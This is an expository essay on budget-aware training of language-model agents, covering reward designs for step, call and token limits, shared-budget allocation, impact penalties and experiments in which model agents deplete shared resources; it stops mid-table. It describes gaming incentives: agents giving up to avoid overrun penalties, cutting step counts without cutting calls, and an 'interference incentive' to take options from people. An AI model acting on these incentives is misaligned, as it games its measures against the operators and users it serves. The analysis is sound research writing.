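Write s(t) for the situation of a task at step t, such as the files the agent has changed and the messages it has sent. Budget-aware training pairs this with the remaining budget, b(t), so the state becomes (s(t), b(t)). The budget starts at b(1) = B, the total for the task, and each action reduces it by that action's cost:

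b(t+1) = b(t) − cost(t).

For example, an agent with ten steps left can read a function's documentation before using it, but an agent with only two left should use the function and finish.

*Budget Allocation Using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) introduced budgeted Markov decision processes, in which the best policy and its expected value are functions of the available budget. An ordinary constrained process has a fixed limit, so changing the limit means solving the problem again. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to environments whose workings the learner has to discover, and tested it on spoken dialogue and autonomous driving.

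A language-model agent's state is text, so the trainer can write the two numbers into it. The broadest comparison of ways to train such an agent is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Tom Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford (October 2026). They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid and handles objects.

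The AppWorld budgets covered steps (turns of the model), API calls (requests to an app) or generated tokens, and the BabyAI budgets covered turns. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate policy for each environment and resource, using six different limits for each policy. The prompt stated the limit, and the environment reported how much was left after every turn. Most of the methods let an attempt exceed its limit, and the environment then reported zero remaining and the size of the overrun. Each group of eight attempts had the same task and the same limit, so the update never compared an attempt limited to 10 steps with one limited to 29.

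### What each reward charges for an overrun

The researchers compared eleven objectives. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let u be the share of the budget that the attempt used, so u = 1.2 means it overspent by 20%. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Six of the objectives are:

| Objective | Return | Success at half the budget | Success 20% over | Failure 20% over |
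|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, u/2) | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(u − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise R + 1 − 2σ(2(u − 1)) | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Dual | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise R − Λ − 0.5 × min(u − 1, 1) | 1 | 0.40 to 0.90 | −0.60 to −0.10 |

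Four more objectives vary the same components. Trunc stops the attempt before the action that would exceed the limit, so an attempt that needs 20% more than the limit to succeed earns nothing. Linear-Mag, which is Dual without Λ, gives that attempt a reward of 0.90. Exp-Mag reduces the reward exponentially, to 0.67. Rate applies only a learned penalty of up to 1, regardless of the size of the overrun. The eleventh objective, GRPO-Std, rewards only success, so the same attempt earns the full 1.

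Λ in Dual is a price that training learns separately for each limit. After every update in which that limit appears, the price for the 9B model changes by

0.06 × (share of attempts over the limit − 0.05),

and stays between 0 and 0.5. The rule resembles the shadow-price update, but the charge is for breaking the limit at all and not for each unit. It also climbs much faster than it falls. If 45% of attempts overspend, the price rises by 0.024 per update and reaches its cap after 21 updates. The fastest possible fall is 0.003, so a return to zero would take at least 167 updates, and the 9B training run lasted 120.

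Linear-Cost is the closest of these to the priced reward. It penalizes each unit used by 1/(2B), up to twice the limit B, which is 0.05 per step under a 10-step limit and about 0.017 under a 29-step one. The gates and Dual don't penalize use within the limit, so under them an agent that can finish a job in 12 steps gains nothing from doing so if its limit is 29. This matters a great deal to anyone who pays for the total use.

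The design also affects whether the agent learns anything from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts under a 10-step limit fail after 11, 12, 14 and 18 steps. Gate gives each of them 0 and Gate-Neg gives each of them −1, so all four advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Linear-Mag gives −0.05, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.40, which still favours the shorter attempts. Such groups are most likely early in training at tight limits, and Lamb and colleagues combined the two penalties in Dual partly for this reason.

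### Results with and without a cost in the reward

The untrained models did badly even though they saw the budget at every turn. With a limit of 36 steps, the most generous tested, the 9B model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within the limit and the 4B model completed 19%. Under token limits, the 9B model stayed within budget in fewer than half its episodes.

GRPO-Std provides the most direct evidence of what an agent learns when its reward does not account for resource use. Its prompts contained the same budget information as the other models' prompts, and its training differed only in the reward. It succeeded within the limit more often than the untrained model. Training taught it to use more resources on harder tasks, but it used about the same amount whatever limit the prompt stated.

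The researchers set the training limits at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of what this model used, so the limits show how much it spent. For the 9B model, the step limits were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. A typical episode therefore took 22 steps, and only about one in a hundred finished in 10, so an agent with that distribution would break a 10-step limit almost every time.

Training on success alone may even have made the model use steps less efficiently. The model was advised in the prompt to combine several API calls in one step. In episodes completed within a 15-step limit, the untrained 9B model made 1.45 calls per step and GRPO-Std made 1.03. A plausible reason is that the general instructions also included a request for small chunks of code, which may be the safer way to succeed when using more steps isn't penalized. The length bias in the original GRPO formula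 can't explain the difference, since all the objectives used Dr. GRPO.

The better budget-based rewards raised both success within the limit and the share of episodes that stayed within it. The table summarises eight combinations of model size, environment and resource. The first column gives each objective's average shortfall from the best of the ten budget-based objectives at each limit, and the second shows how often it was the best or tied for best.

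| Objective | Average shortfall (percentage points) | Best at a given limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8 |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4 |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1 |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 14.0 |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 7.8 |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1 |
| Rate | 7.46 | 3.1 |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6 |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 3.1 |

The top four methods are too close to rank. Most comparisons used one training run per method. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the methods with new random seeds, results varied by around ten points at intermediate limits for Linear-Mag and by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate. Gate is the simplest of the four and would be a sensible first choice for anyone who cares only about success within a limit.

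The gap between Gate and Trunc is more informative. Both give no reward for a success that comes too late, but Gate lets the attempt finish. If another attempt in the group succeeds in time, the late one gets a negative advantage, and the update discourages the actions that led to the overrun, including those after the limit. Under Trunc those later actions never happen, so the agent can't learn from them. Gate takes more computing time in training.

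The learned behaviour carried over to limits between the six AppWorld training values and, for steps and API calls, to limits outside their range. It also held on a harder set of 417 AppWorld tasks that included unfamiliar apps. The researchers then tested the step-budget agents, without retraining, on ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. Across 3,116 scenarios with limits from 2 to 14 steps, agents trained with the stronger objectives generally still outperformed the untrained model and GRPO-Std. ASTRA has different tools, but the researchers gave it the same Python interface as AppWorld, so the agents were adapting to new tasks more than to a new way of working.

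The agents saved some steps by making more API calls in each step, and the step budget did not count calls. Under a 10-step limit, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 under a 32-step limit. The prompt advised this, and it is a good way to save steps, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls. The agents' reasoning tokens also didn't count toward step or call limits. An operator who pays for tokens and calls could therefore see the step count fall with little change in the bill. Each of these policies manages one resource, and Lamb and colleagues leave joint budgets to future work.

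### Success within the limit versus compliance

*Compliance* is the share of episodes that end within the limit, whether or not they succeed, so an agent that gives up immediately would have perfect compliance without solving anything. Gate-Neg generally produced the highest compliance, but its average shortfall in success was 6.00 points, compared with 3.33 for Gate.

The rewards explain the difference. Suppose an agent with few tokens left could write one last block of code, with a 40% chance of completing the task in time and a 60% chance of running over the limit. Under Gate, trying is worth 0.40 and giving up is worth 0, so the agent should try. Under Gate-Neg, trying is worth 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so it should give up. *BAGEN* (2026) tests how accurately agents can estimate the tokens they still need, which also affects how well they make this choice.

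*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies the same incentive in a controller, a program that decides how long another model reasons. If the controller is penalised only for exceeding the budget, it can avoid the penalty by stopping on questions it has not solved. The paper proposes also penalising wrong answers that leave budget unused, with a penalty that grows with the amount left. This may suit a single question with its own budget, but it is a poor rule for a shared budget because it pushes the agent to use up the budget on hopeless questions, which an efficient allocation would abandon first.

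If an outside program stops the agent at the limit, success within the limit is the right target, because any overrun becomes a failure. Compliance matters more when nothing stops the agent, or when stopping it halfway would leave its work in a bad state. No objective achieved full compliance in every setting, so a strict limit still needs a hard cap.

### Rewarding the part of the budget that stays unspent

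Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained an agent called AnySearch to answer questions within a stated limit on searches, and rewarded it for using fewer searches than the limit allowed. In the first phase of training, the limit fell gradually from 5 to 1. At every turn, the agent saw how many searches it had used and how many remained, along with a prompt to consider whether another was worthwhile. In the second phase, it saw only the limit, at the start, and had to keep count itself.

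A correct answer earns a bonus equal to the unspent share of the budget multiplied by a score that compares the attempt with the other correct attempts in its group. The score runs from 1 for the fewest searches to about 0 for the most. If three attempts answer correctly within a limit of 5 searches, using 1, 2 and 4, their bonuses are 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0 = 0. The trainer multiplies the bonus by a weight proportional to the share of attempts in the group that were correct, so the agent has little incentive to save searches on questions it usually gets wrong.

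On one benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus answered 37.5% of questions correctly, with 0.342 correct answers per search. Without the bonus, it answered 34.8% correctly, with 0.226 correct answers per search. Dividing accuracy by correct answers per search gives about 1.10 searches per question with the bonus and 1.54 without, so leaving search use out of the reward increased searching by about 40% without improving accuracy. A bonus fixed at full strength gave 35.4% accuracy and about 1.08 searches per question, so the benefit of the adjustable weight was mostly higher accuracy rather than fewer searches.

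AnySearch also did slightly better with larger search limits than it had trained on. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, accuracy rose from about 40% with 5 searches to about 42% with 8.

These results are more favourable to early penalties on resource use than those of Lamb and colleagues, who found that penalising use within the limit did not necessarily improve success there. But success within a limit is the wrong measure for judging such a penalty if the operator can use the leftover budget elsewhere, because two agents with the same success rate score equally even if one uses half as many steps.

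DeepSeek uses a version of the charge without any limit. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the prompt states an effort level e from 1 to 100, and training subtracts a penalty proportional to the number of reasoning tokens, up to a maximum. The rate per token is

k(e) = k₀ × e^(−(e − e_min)/τ),

where the e raised to a power is the usual mathematical constant, e_min is the lowest effort level in training and τ controls how quickly the rate falls. Customers choose among three settings, "low", "high" and "max", which correspond to levels 50, 75 and 100. In the terms of the previous section, they are choosing a price instead of a limit.

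### Controlling the budget without training

Developers can also add budget control to a model that has already been trained. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that allowing more tool calls does little on its own to improve results. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3% with a limit of 10 calls per tool and 12.6% with a limit of 100. Even with the higher limit, it made only about 14 searches per question. The researchers then added a short guide to using the budget and a running display of the calls used and remaining. This raised the score to 12.8% at a limit of 10 and 14.6% at a limit of 100.

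So a display can help a large model without any training, but the small untrained models in AppWorld did poorly with the same kind of display. Sun and colleagues also tested BATS, a system from Liu and colleagues that adds planning and checking to the display. With a 7-billion-parameter model, BATS averaged 22.7% across seven benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for AnySearch. The ability to act on a stated budget may depend on model size, and current models may need less training for it than either comparison suggests.

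Another approach leaves the spending decisions to a search program. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, arrange an agent's partial lines of investigation in a tree. After each tool call, the same model scores how much progress the call made. The program then picks a line to extend, with probability proportional to

V^(1/r),

where V is the line's score and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. Suppose two lines score 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, the program picks the better one two times in three. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4, the odds become 16 to 1, and it picks the better one 94% of the time. Exploration gives way to finishing as the money runs out.

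With a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, the tree search answered 33.8% of questions correctly using 5 tool calls, compared with 33.4% for a majority vote over repeated independent attempts using 20 calls. In a separate test with 10 calls, adding the budget exponent to the tree and the scores raised accuracy from 30.9% to 38.8%. However, the program generally keeps searching until it reaches the limit, even after it has found an acceptable answer, so it leaves little of the budget for other tasks.

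Commercial services combine a visible budget with an enforced one. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a feature in beta, gives some Claude models an advisory countdown of the tokens left for a whole job, including tool results. Anthropic warns that a budget far too small for the job can lead the model to refuse it or stop early, and recommends measuring typical use before setting one. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced spending cap on a single session. When spending reaches the cap, the platform pauses the session and keeps its files and conversation, so the operator can raise the cap and continue.

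### When savings on one task may cover another

Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a limit of 10 steps and half have a limit of 30, and the agent takes 15 steps on every task. Its average is below the average limit of 20, but it exceeds the limit on every 10-step task.

Lamb and colleagues warn about this problem. If the constraint is *pooled*, meaning that it applies to the average over all the limits in training, a policy can break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. A pooled constraint on the frequency of overruns has the same weakness. With six equally common limits and a permitted overrun rate of 5%, an agent could overspend on 30% of tasks at the tightest limit if it never did so at the others. Rate and Dual therefore use a separate constraint for each limit b:

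P(C > b, given limit b) ≤ 0.05.

The separate constraints also limit the probability of an overrun instead of average use. Under a 20-step limit, an agent that takes 21 steps on 90% of tasks and 5 on the rest averages only 19.4 steps, even though it usually exceeds the limit. Because the learned penalty for overruns is capped, even the separate constraints don't guarantee an overrun rate of 5%.

Whether pooling is a fault depends on who pays for the steps. If each limit comes from a different customer, the customer who allowed 10 steps and got a bill for 15 has a legitimate complaint, even if another customer saved money. If one organisation pays for everything, the limits of 10 and 30 are only its own guesses about what each task needs, and the total matters. An agent that takes 15 steps every time then saves a quarter of the allowance. A company whose departments have their own budgets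 should pool tasks within a department but not across departments.

Even when pooling is the aim, a pooled constraint in training does not ensure that the agent stays within the actual total budget, because the constraint holds only for the mixture of tasks in training. If nine out of ten tasks next month have the 10-step limit, the average allowance falls to 12 steps, and an agent that still averages 15 exceeds the total by a quarter.

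Separate constraints also pool tasks to some extent, because each one averages over all the tasks with the same limit. If 5% of those tasks are very hard, an agent could exceed the limit on every one of them and still meet the target. A customer who sends only very hard tasks would then see an overrun every time.

### Dividing a shared total among tasks

All of these training methods reset the budget with each task, so an agent can stay within every limit and still spend the month's money by the tenth day if the limits add up to too much. Something other than this training has to set the size of each limit.

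Boutilier and Lu designed their budgeted processes to divide a shared budget among many tasks that interact only by drawing on it. For each task, they calculate the expected value at every possible budget. Dividing the shared budget is then a version of the knapsack problem, in which the allocator picks one budget level per task. In their model, each extra unit of budget is worth no more than the one before, so the allocator can divide the budget optimally with a greedy rule that gives each successive portion to the task where it adds the most value.

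The same method could work with a budget-trained agent, whose success rate at each limit is easy to measure. Suppose it has these success rates:

| Limit | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 70% | 30% |
| 20 steps | 75% | 50% |
| 30 steps | 76% | 65% |

With 2,000 steps for 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, a limit of 20 steps per task gives 62.5 expected successes. The greedy rule gives each easy task 10 steps and each hard task 30, which raises expected successes to 67.5. The last 10 steps it allocates raise a task's chance of success by 15 percentage points, or 0.015 expected successes per step, which is again the shadow price.

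The rule can fail on the S-shaped accuracy curves that Wan and colleagues measured, because it is based only on the next portion. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) divides a budget in a similar way among tasks whose state the agent can only partly observe. Its proof that extra budget has diminishing value holds only when the state is fully observable and results are predictable. The method also fixes the split before work begins, so an operator whose tasks arrive over a month would have to keep revising it as the pool shrinks.

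An agent trained on limits that reset would probably do badly if it were shown the balance of the shared account as its remaining budget, instead of an allocation for each task. In AppWorld, the budget-trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated limit was larger, and their training did not reward them for leaving any of the budget unused. Shown the whole month's balance, such an agent would likely spend generously on the first tasks and sparingly on the last, regardless of which needed the money.

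A better arrangement gives each task its own limit and returns any unused budget to the pool. The reward should also penalize use within the limit, as Linear-Cost and AnySearch do, because under Gate the agent has no reason to use less than its limit.

Training can also make several tasks share one budget, if they fit in the same episode. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, put three mathematics problems in one prompt and gave the model 8,000 tokens for all of them. The accuracy part of the reward is the share of the three that the model answers correctly, and an unfinished problem counts as wrong. There is no token penalty, so extra reasoning on the first problem lowers the reward only when it leaves too few tokens for another. If the extra reasoning raises the chance of solving the first problem by 0.10 but leaves too few tokens for the third, which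 the model would otherwise have solved half the time, the expected reward changes by (0.10 − 0.50)/3, or about −0.13.

During 1,000 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model, the average length of the joint answer fell from 6,867 tokens to 5,034, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. When given problems one at a time across nine benchmarks, the trained model used 24% fewer tokens than the model it started from and scored slightly higher, 69.7% against 68.8%. Yang and colleagues did not report the same benchmarks for a model trained on single problems, so part of the reduction could come from the additional training itself. Their model also sees all three problems before it starts, whereas an agent with a monthly budget has to reserve some of it for tasks it has not yet received.

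## Accounting for depleted stocks and lost options

A resource-use meter counts what an agent takes from a renewable stock, but not how much less the stock can supply later. It also doesn't count lost options, which may not involve using any units of a resource.

### A stock that grows back

Suppose a stock starts at 100 units. An agent may take up to 50 units per episode, each worth 1. Whatever it leaves grows by 25% before the next episode, up to a ceiling of 100. If the stock is S and the agent takes h, the next episode starts with

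S′ = min(100, 1.25 × (S − h)).

An agent that maximises the return of each episode takes as much as it can every time. The table compares it with one that always takes 20, which leaves 80 to grow back to 100.

| Episode | Stock, taking the most | Harvest | Total so far | Total so far, taking 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 115.6 | 60 |
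| 4 | 0 | 0 | 115.6 | 80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 115.6 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 115.6 | 120 |

The agent that takes 20 is ahead by the sixth episode and can continue for ever.

Taking the most is a poor plan even over three episodes. Harvests of 28, 50 and 50 do better, totaling 128, because the units left in the first episode have time to grow. Over six episodes, the best plan is 20, 20, 20, 28, 50 and 50, which totals 188. A harvest of 20 is therefore right only while the end is far off, and the operator has to tell the agent whether it is, because the agent can't learn this from a single episode.

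Whether to leave resources in the stock also depends on the operator's patience. A unit left in a growing stock becomes 1.25 units by the next episode, so leaving it is worthwhile only if the operator values a unit then at more than 0.8 of a unit now.

### Why the price has to follow the stock

Suppose the operator deducts a constant penalty p for each unit harvested, as for metered spending. The agent's return is (1 − p)h, so it takes 50 units if p is below 1 and none if p is above 1. If p is exactly 1, all harvests are equally good, so no constant penalty makes 20 the single best choice.

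*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a similar jump for penalties on an agent's overall effect on its surroundings. A designer who lowers the penalty in fixed steps may skip the useful settings and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

Diminishing returns remove the jump but leave a worse problem, because the agent takes the same harvest at any stock that allows it. If a harvest of h is worth h − h²/100, the last unit of a 20-unit harvest is worth 0.6, so a penalty of 0.6 per unit makes the agent take 20. If an accident cuts the stock to 62.5, the agent still takes 20, which exceeds the regrowth, and the stock falls to 53.1, 41.4, 26.8 and then 8.4.

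A rule that depends on the stock avoids this. For example, the agent could take only what exceeds 80 units. Starting from 62.5 units, it would take nothing for two episodes, then 17.7 units, then 20 in each later episode. An equivalent penalty per unit taken would be zero above 80 units and at least 1.25 below, because each unit left below that level becomes at least 1.25 units later.

Another stock-dependent rule is to take no more than grows back. This is the standard threshold in GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery or similar resource. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the group must take at most half of the current stock because the fish double each month. The corresponding limit here is a fifth. This keeps the stock from shrinking but doesn't rebuild it. After the accident, it would allow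 12.5 units per episode forever, and the rule that first lets the stock recover would overtake it by the sixth episode.

The right limit also changes when the resource does. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a version of GovSim in which five agents each need 7 units per round and the lake's capacity can fall. With a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 units per round. With a capacity of 65, it can supply only 32.5. A quota of 50 would then leave 15 fish, which would grow back to 30, too few to meet the quota in the next round. With a capacity of 56, the lake supplies 28, less than the 35 the agents need, so no harvesting rule can support all five indefinitely. They have to reduce their needs or bring in supplies from outside.

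To follow such a rule, the agent must observe the stock level and train on depleted stocks. Resets make the second requirement easy to miss. If every training episode starts with 100 units, an agent that is penalized correctly for using them may still learn to always take 20, the fixed quota that fails after an accident.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Many lost options have no stock level to put into a price. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a more general charge. Damage matters, they argue, partly because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. They therefore add an auxiliary reward for what the agent could still do once it finishes:

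1. Draw a possible later task i from a distribution F. In the paper, each task is to bring the environment into one particular state, and every state is equally likely.
2. Calculate the number of steps, N(i), that the best policy would need to complete the task from the state the agent has left behind. The task is worth γ^N(i), where γ is slightly below 1, or zero if it has become impossible.
3. Average over the possible tasks and multiply by a weight β.

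At the end of the current task, the auxiliary reward is

β × Σ F(i) × γ^N(i).

The agent also receives a small share (1 − γ) of this amount at each earlier step. The researchers set β to the highest value that still lets the agent complete its current task.

For example, suppose one later task in ten needs a certain log file, which takes five steps to retrieve. With γ = 0.99, the file contributes 0.1 × 0.95β, or 0.095β, to the reward, and an agent that deletes it loses that amount. This predicted loss counts in the current episode's reward, so ordinary training can teach the agent to avoid it.

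### Keeping the agent from protecting options against people

The basic reward has a serious flaw, which is that it encourages the agent to preserve options even when somebody else is entitled to use them up. In one of the paper's test worlds, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, later tasks involving it will be impossible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

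Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive* and show how easily it arises. Suppose the world will move from state 0 to state 1 by itself and can never return, but the agent can prevent the move. From state 0 the agent could still reach either state, so staying there keeps both later tasks possible. The agent gains by preventing the move whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1).

With γ = 0.99, it interferes unless the task for state 1 is at least 100 times as likely as the task for state 0.

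The remedy is a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. A hypothetical reference agent follows the baseline from the start of the episode, and then both agents attempt the later task. The task is worth γ^max(N, N′), where N is the number of steps the actual agent needs and N′ is the number the reference agent needs. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the actual agent earns nothing for saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline, so an agent has no reason to depart from the baseline except to do its current task.

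Tests of the method used Q-learning agents in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent can push a box into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or take a longer route and push it sideways. Two more worlds have coins to collect and boxes in the way. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
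|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding an agent for staying able to return to its starting state fails whenever the task makes a return impossible. For instance, a coin disappears when the agent collects it. Whatever the agent does next, it has lost the reward for being able to return, so further damage carries no additional penalty.

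The exact calculation ran out of memory in the three-coin world. A small neural network could estimate the values there, but the agent using it still caused about a third as much damage as an agent with no auxiliary reward. A language-model agent working on a company's servers faces far more possible states than this tiny world has.

### Which tasks, and compared with what

Giving every state equal weight is reasonable on a small grid. On a server, almost every possible arrangement of the files is one nobody would want, so the few important options would get almost no weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the task distribution from human feedback, but this requires some of the work the method was meant to save.

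Lindner and colleagues argue that any measure of this kind requires saying what is valuable. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small mass of toxic waste, and another produces a larger mass of harmless gas. The penalty favours the toxic reaction, and changing the size of the penalty doesn't fix this.

The choice of tasks also determines whether the reward penalizes gradual depletion. In the fishery-like example, consider one later task that requires a full stock of 100, where each step is one episode without a harvest. After the first harvest of 50, the stock starts at 62.5 and takes three steps to recover, so the task is worth 0.99³, or about 0.97, instead of 1. After the second harvest, recovery takes nine steps and the task is worth about 0.91. The third harvest takes the last unit and reduces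 the value to zero. The auxiliary reward therefore strongly penalizes taking the last unit but barely penalizes the two harvests that depleted the rest. A designer who cares about depletion should include later tasks that span many episodes, such as supplying 20 units in each of the next fifty. The paper considers only one later task at a time.

The baseline also raises problems. Doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when an agent is driving on a motorway, as Lindner and colleagues point out. The starting point of the comparison matters too. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the comparison restarts at every step, a broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. If the comparison runs from the beginning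 of the episode, the agent has a reason to close the door, but this baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own work. An agent asked to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken by default.

### Small effects that add up

Restarting the comparison has the same weakness across episodes. If each episode's baseline starts from the state the previous episode left, the comparison no longer counts earlier damage. An agent allowed to destroy 2% of the remaining options in each episode could leave only about 36% of the original options after fifty episodes.

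Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had earlier suggested limiting an agent's total impact with a "budget", and noted that the hard part is defining a change to the environment. In 2018, *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed measuring such a budget in units equal to the effect of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. The designer would allow the agent a fixed number of units.

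The same post describes how a budget can fail if it applies only to plans. Suppose pressing a button incurs a penalty of 0.1 and should bring a benefit of 0.5. The agent would never plan more than five presses, because the penalties would then exceed the benefit. But if the benefit keeps failing to arrive, the agent makes a new plan after each press and could go on pressing indefinitely. The post proposes counting the penalties for past actions as well. For an agent that works in separate episodes, that count would have to carry over from one episode to the next.

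In one test from *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, an agent that has already broken one vase should still walk around a second, so the penalties for separate effects have to add up. The post also covers effects that look harmless one at a time. In one example, a cook's choice of breakfast for an undecided voter determines an election. A single choice like this may be acceptable, but an agent that decides many close outcomes could push important parts of the world in a direction nobody chose.

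Small effects accumulate faster when they point in the same direction. A hundred independent effects of size 1, each equally likely to help or harm, typically leave a net effect of about 10. If they all point the same way, the total is 100. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so their effects are more likely to add up in one direction than to cancel out.

Regrowth can make a small excess much worse. In the stock example, a harvest of 21 instead of 20 exceeds the regrowth of a full stock by only one unit, but an agent that takes 21 every episode starts the fourteenth with only 14 units left. A per-episode limit on overharvesting would have to be almost zero to prevent this, whereas a limit on how far the stock may fall would stop the decline early.

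### How language models manage a renewable stock

Beyond these calculations of what an agent should do, several experiments show how language models behave. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple text-based resource problems, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the models saw the full history of their actions and the separate rewards for each objective.

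In the sustainability problem, the next stock was

min(20, (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1).

Claude tended to take too much and slow the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to let the stock fill up and then take too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 at the end, with the stock at its ceiling of 20. Under the formula, it could have taken 5 at every step, so it gave up about two-fifths of a sustainable harvest.

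In another problem, *homeostasis*, the aim is to keep a quantity near a target, so too much is as bad as too little. Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target, but when they had two to manage, they sometimes drove one far past its target. In the paper's most extreme example, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly at first, then made larger and larger additions and ended almost 11,000 units above a target of 100.

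In the problem with diminishing returns, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two goals, each rewarded by the logarithm of its running total. In one run, Claude put nearly everything into one goal, which reached 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. An even split would have earned about 337 points instead of 254, before counting a separate penalty for imbalance.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate types of failure and did not report how often each type occurred. The two models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. The runs are more useful for showing when failures start. Many failures began only after dozens of good steps, so a short test would have missed them.

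Newer models show a clearer pattern in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of one model played households with their own batteries and a shared energy reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and started half full, the level at which it regrew fastest. After using their own supplies, the households together needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. They could also cut some of their demand or contribute energy. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity service going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents were not asked to cooperate and could not communicate.

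The researchers changed only the regrowth rate. When the reserve could regrow by 11 kWh or more per round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it at or very near its most productive level. With a maximum regrowth of 10 kWh, all three models let it fall below that level. At 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs effectively emptied it. The households then had to buy energy from the grid, over 93% of it in the second half of the 24 rounds. If wear on the reserve is ignored, they could have held its level by cutting their requests by about a sixth.

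Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what households would do if each maximised only its own service. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, such households preserve the reserve, but with 0.90 they deplete it much as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The models acted as if they gave too little weight to later rounds, though poor planning or a failure to understand the regrowth would look the same. More reasoning reduced Gemini's average shortfall below the most productive level from 46% to 10%, but didn't help the other two models.

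### When every user has a separate agent

Each household in that experiment had its own agent, a common arrangement when people share a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measures how much this arrangement worsens outcomes by comparing a *coordinator*, one agent that serves all the users, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement.

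The closest environment to a shared budget has 4 to 16 researchers whose agents run jobs overnight on a common allowance of tokens. In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the allowance is 100 million. The agents have to infer how important each job is from its deadline and the consequences of missing it. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible total:

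| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
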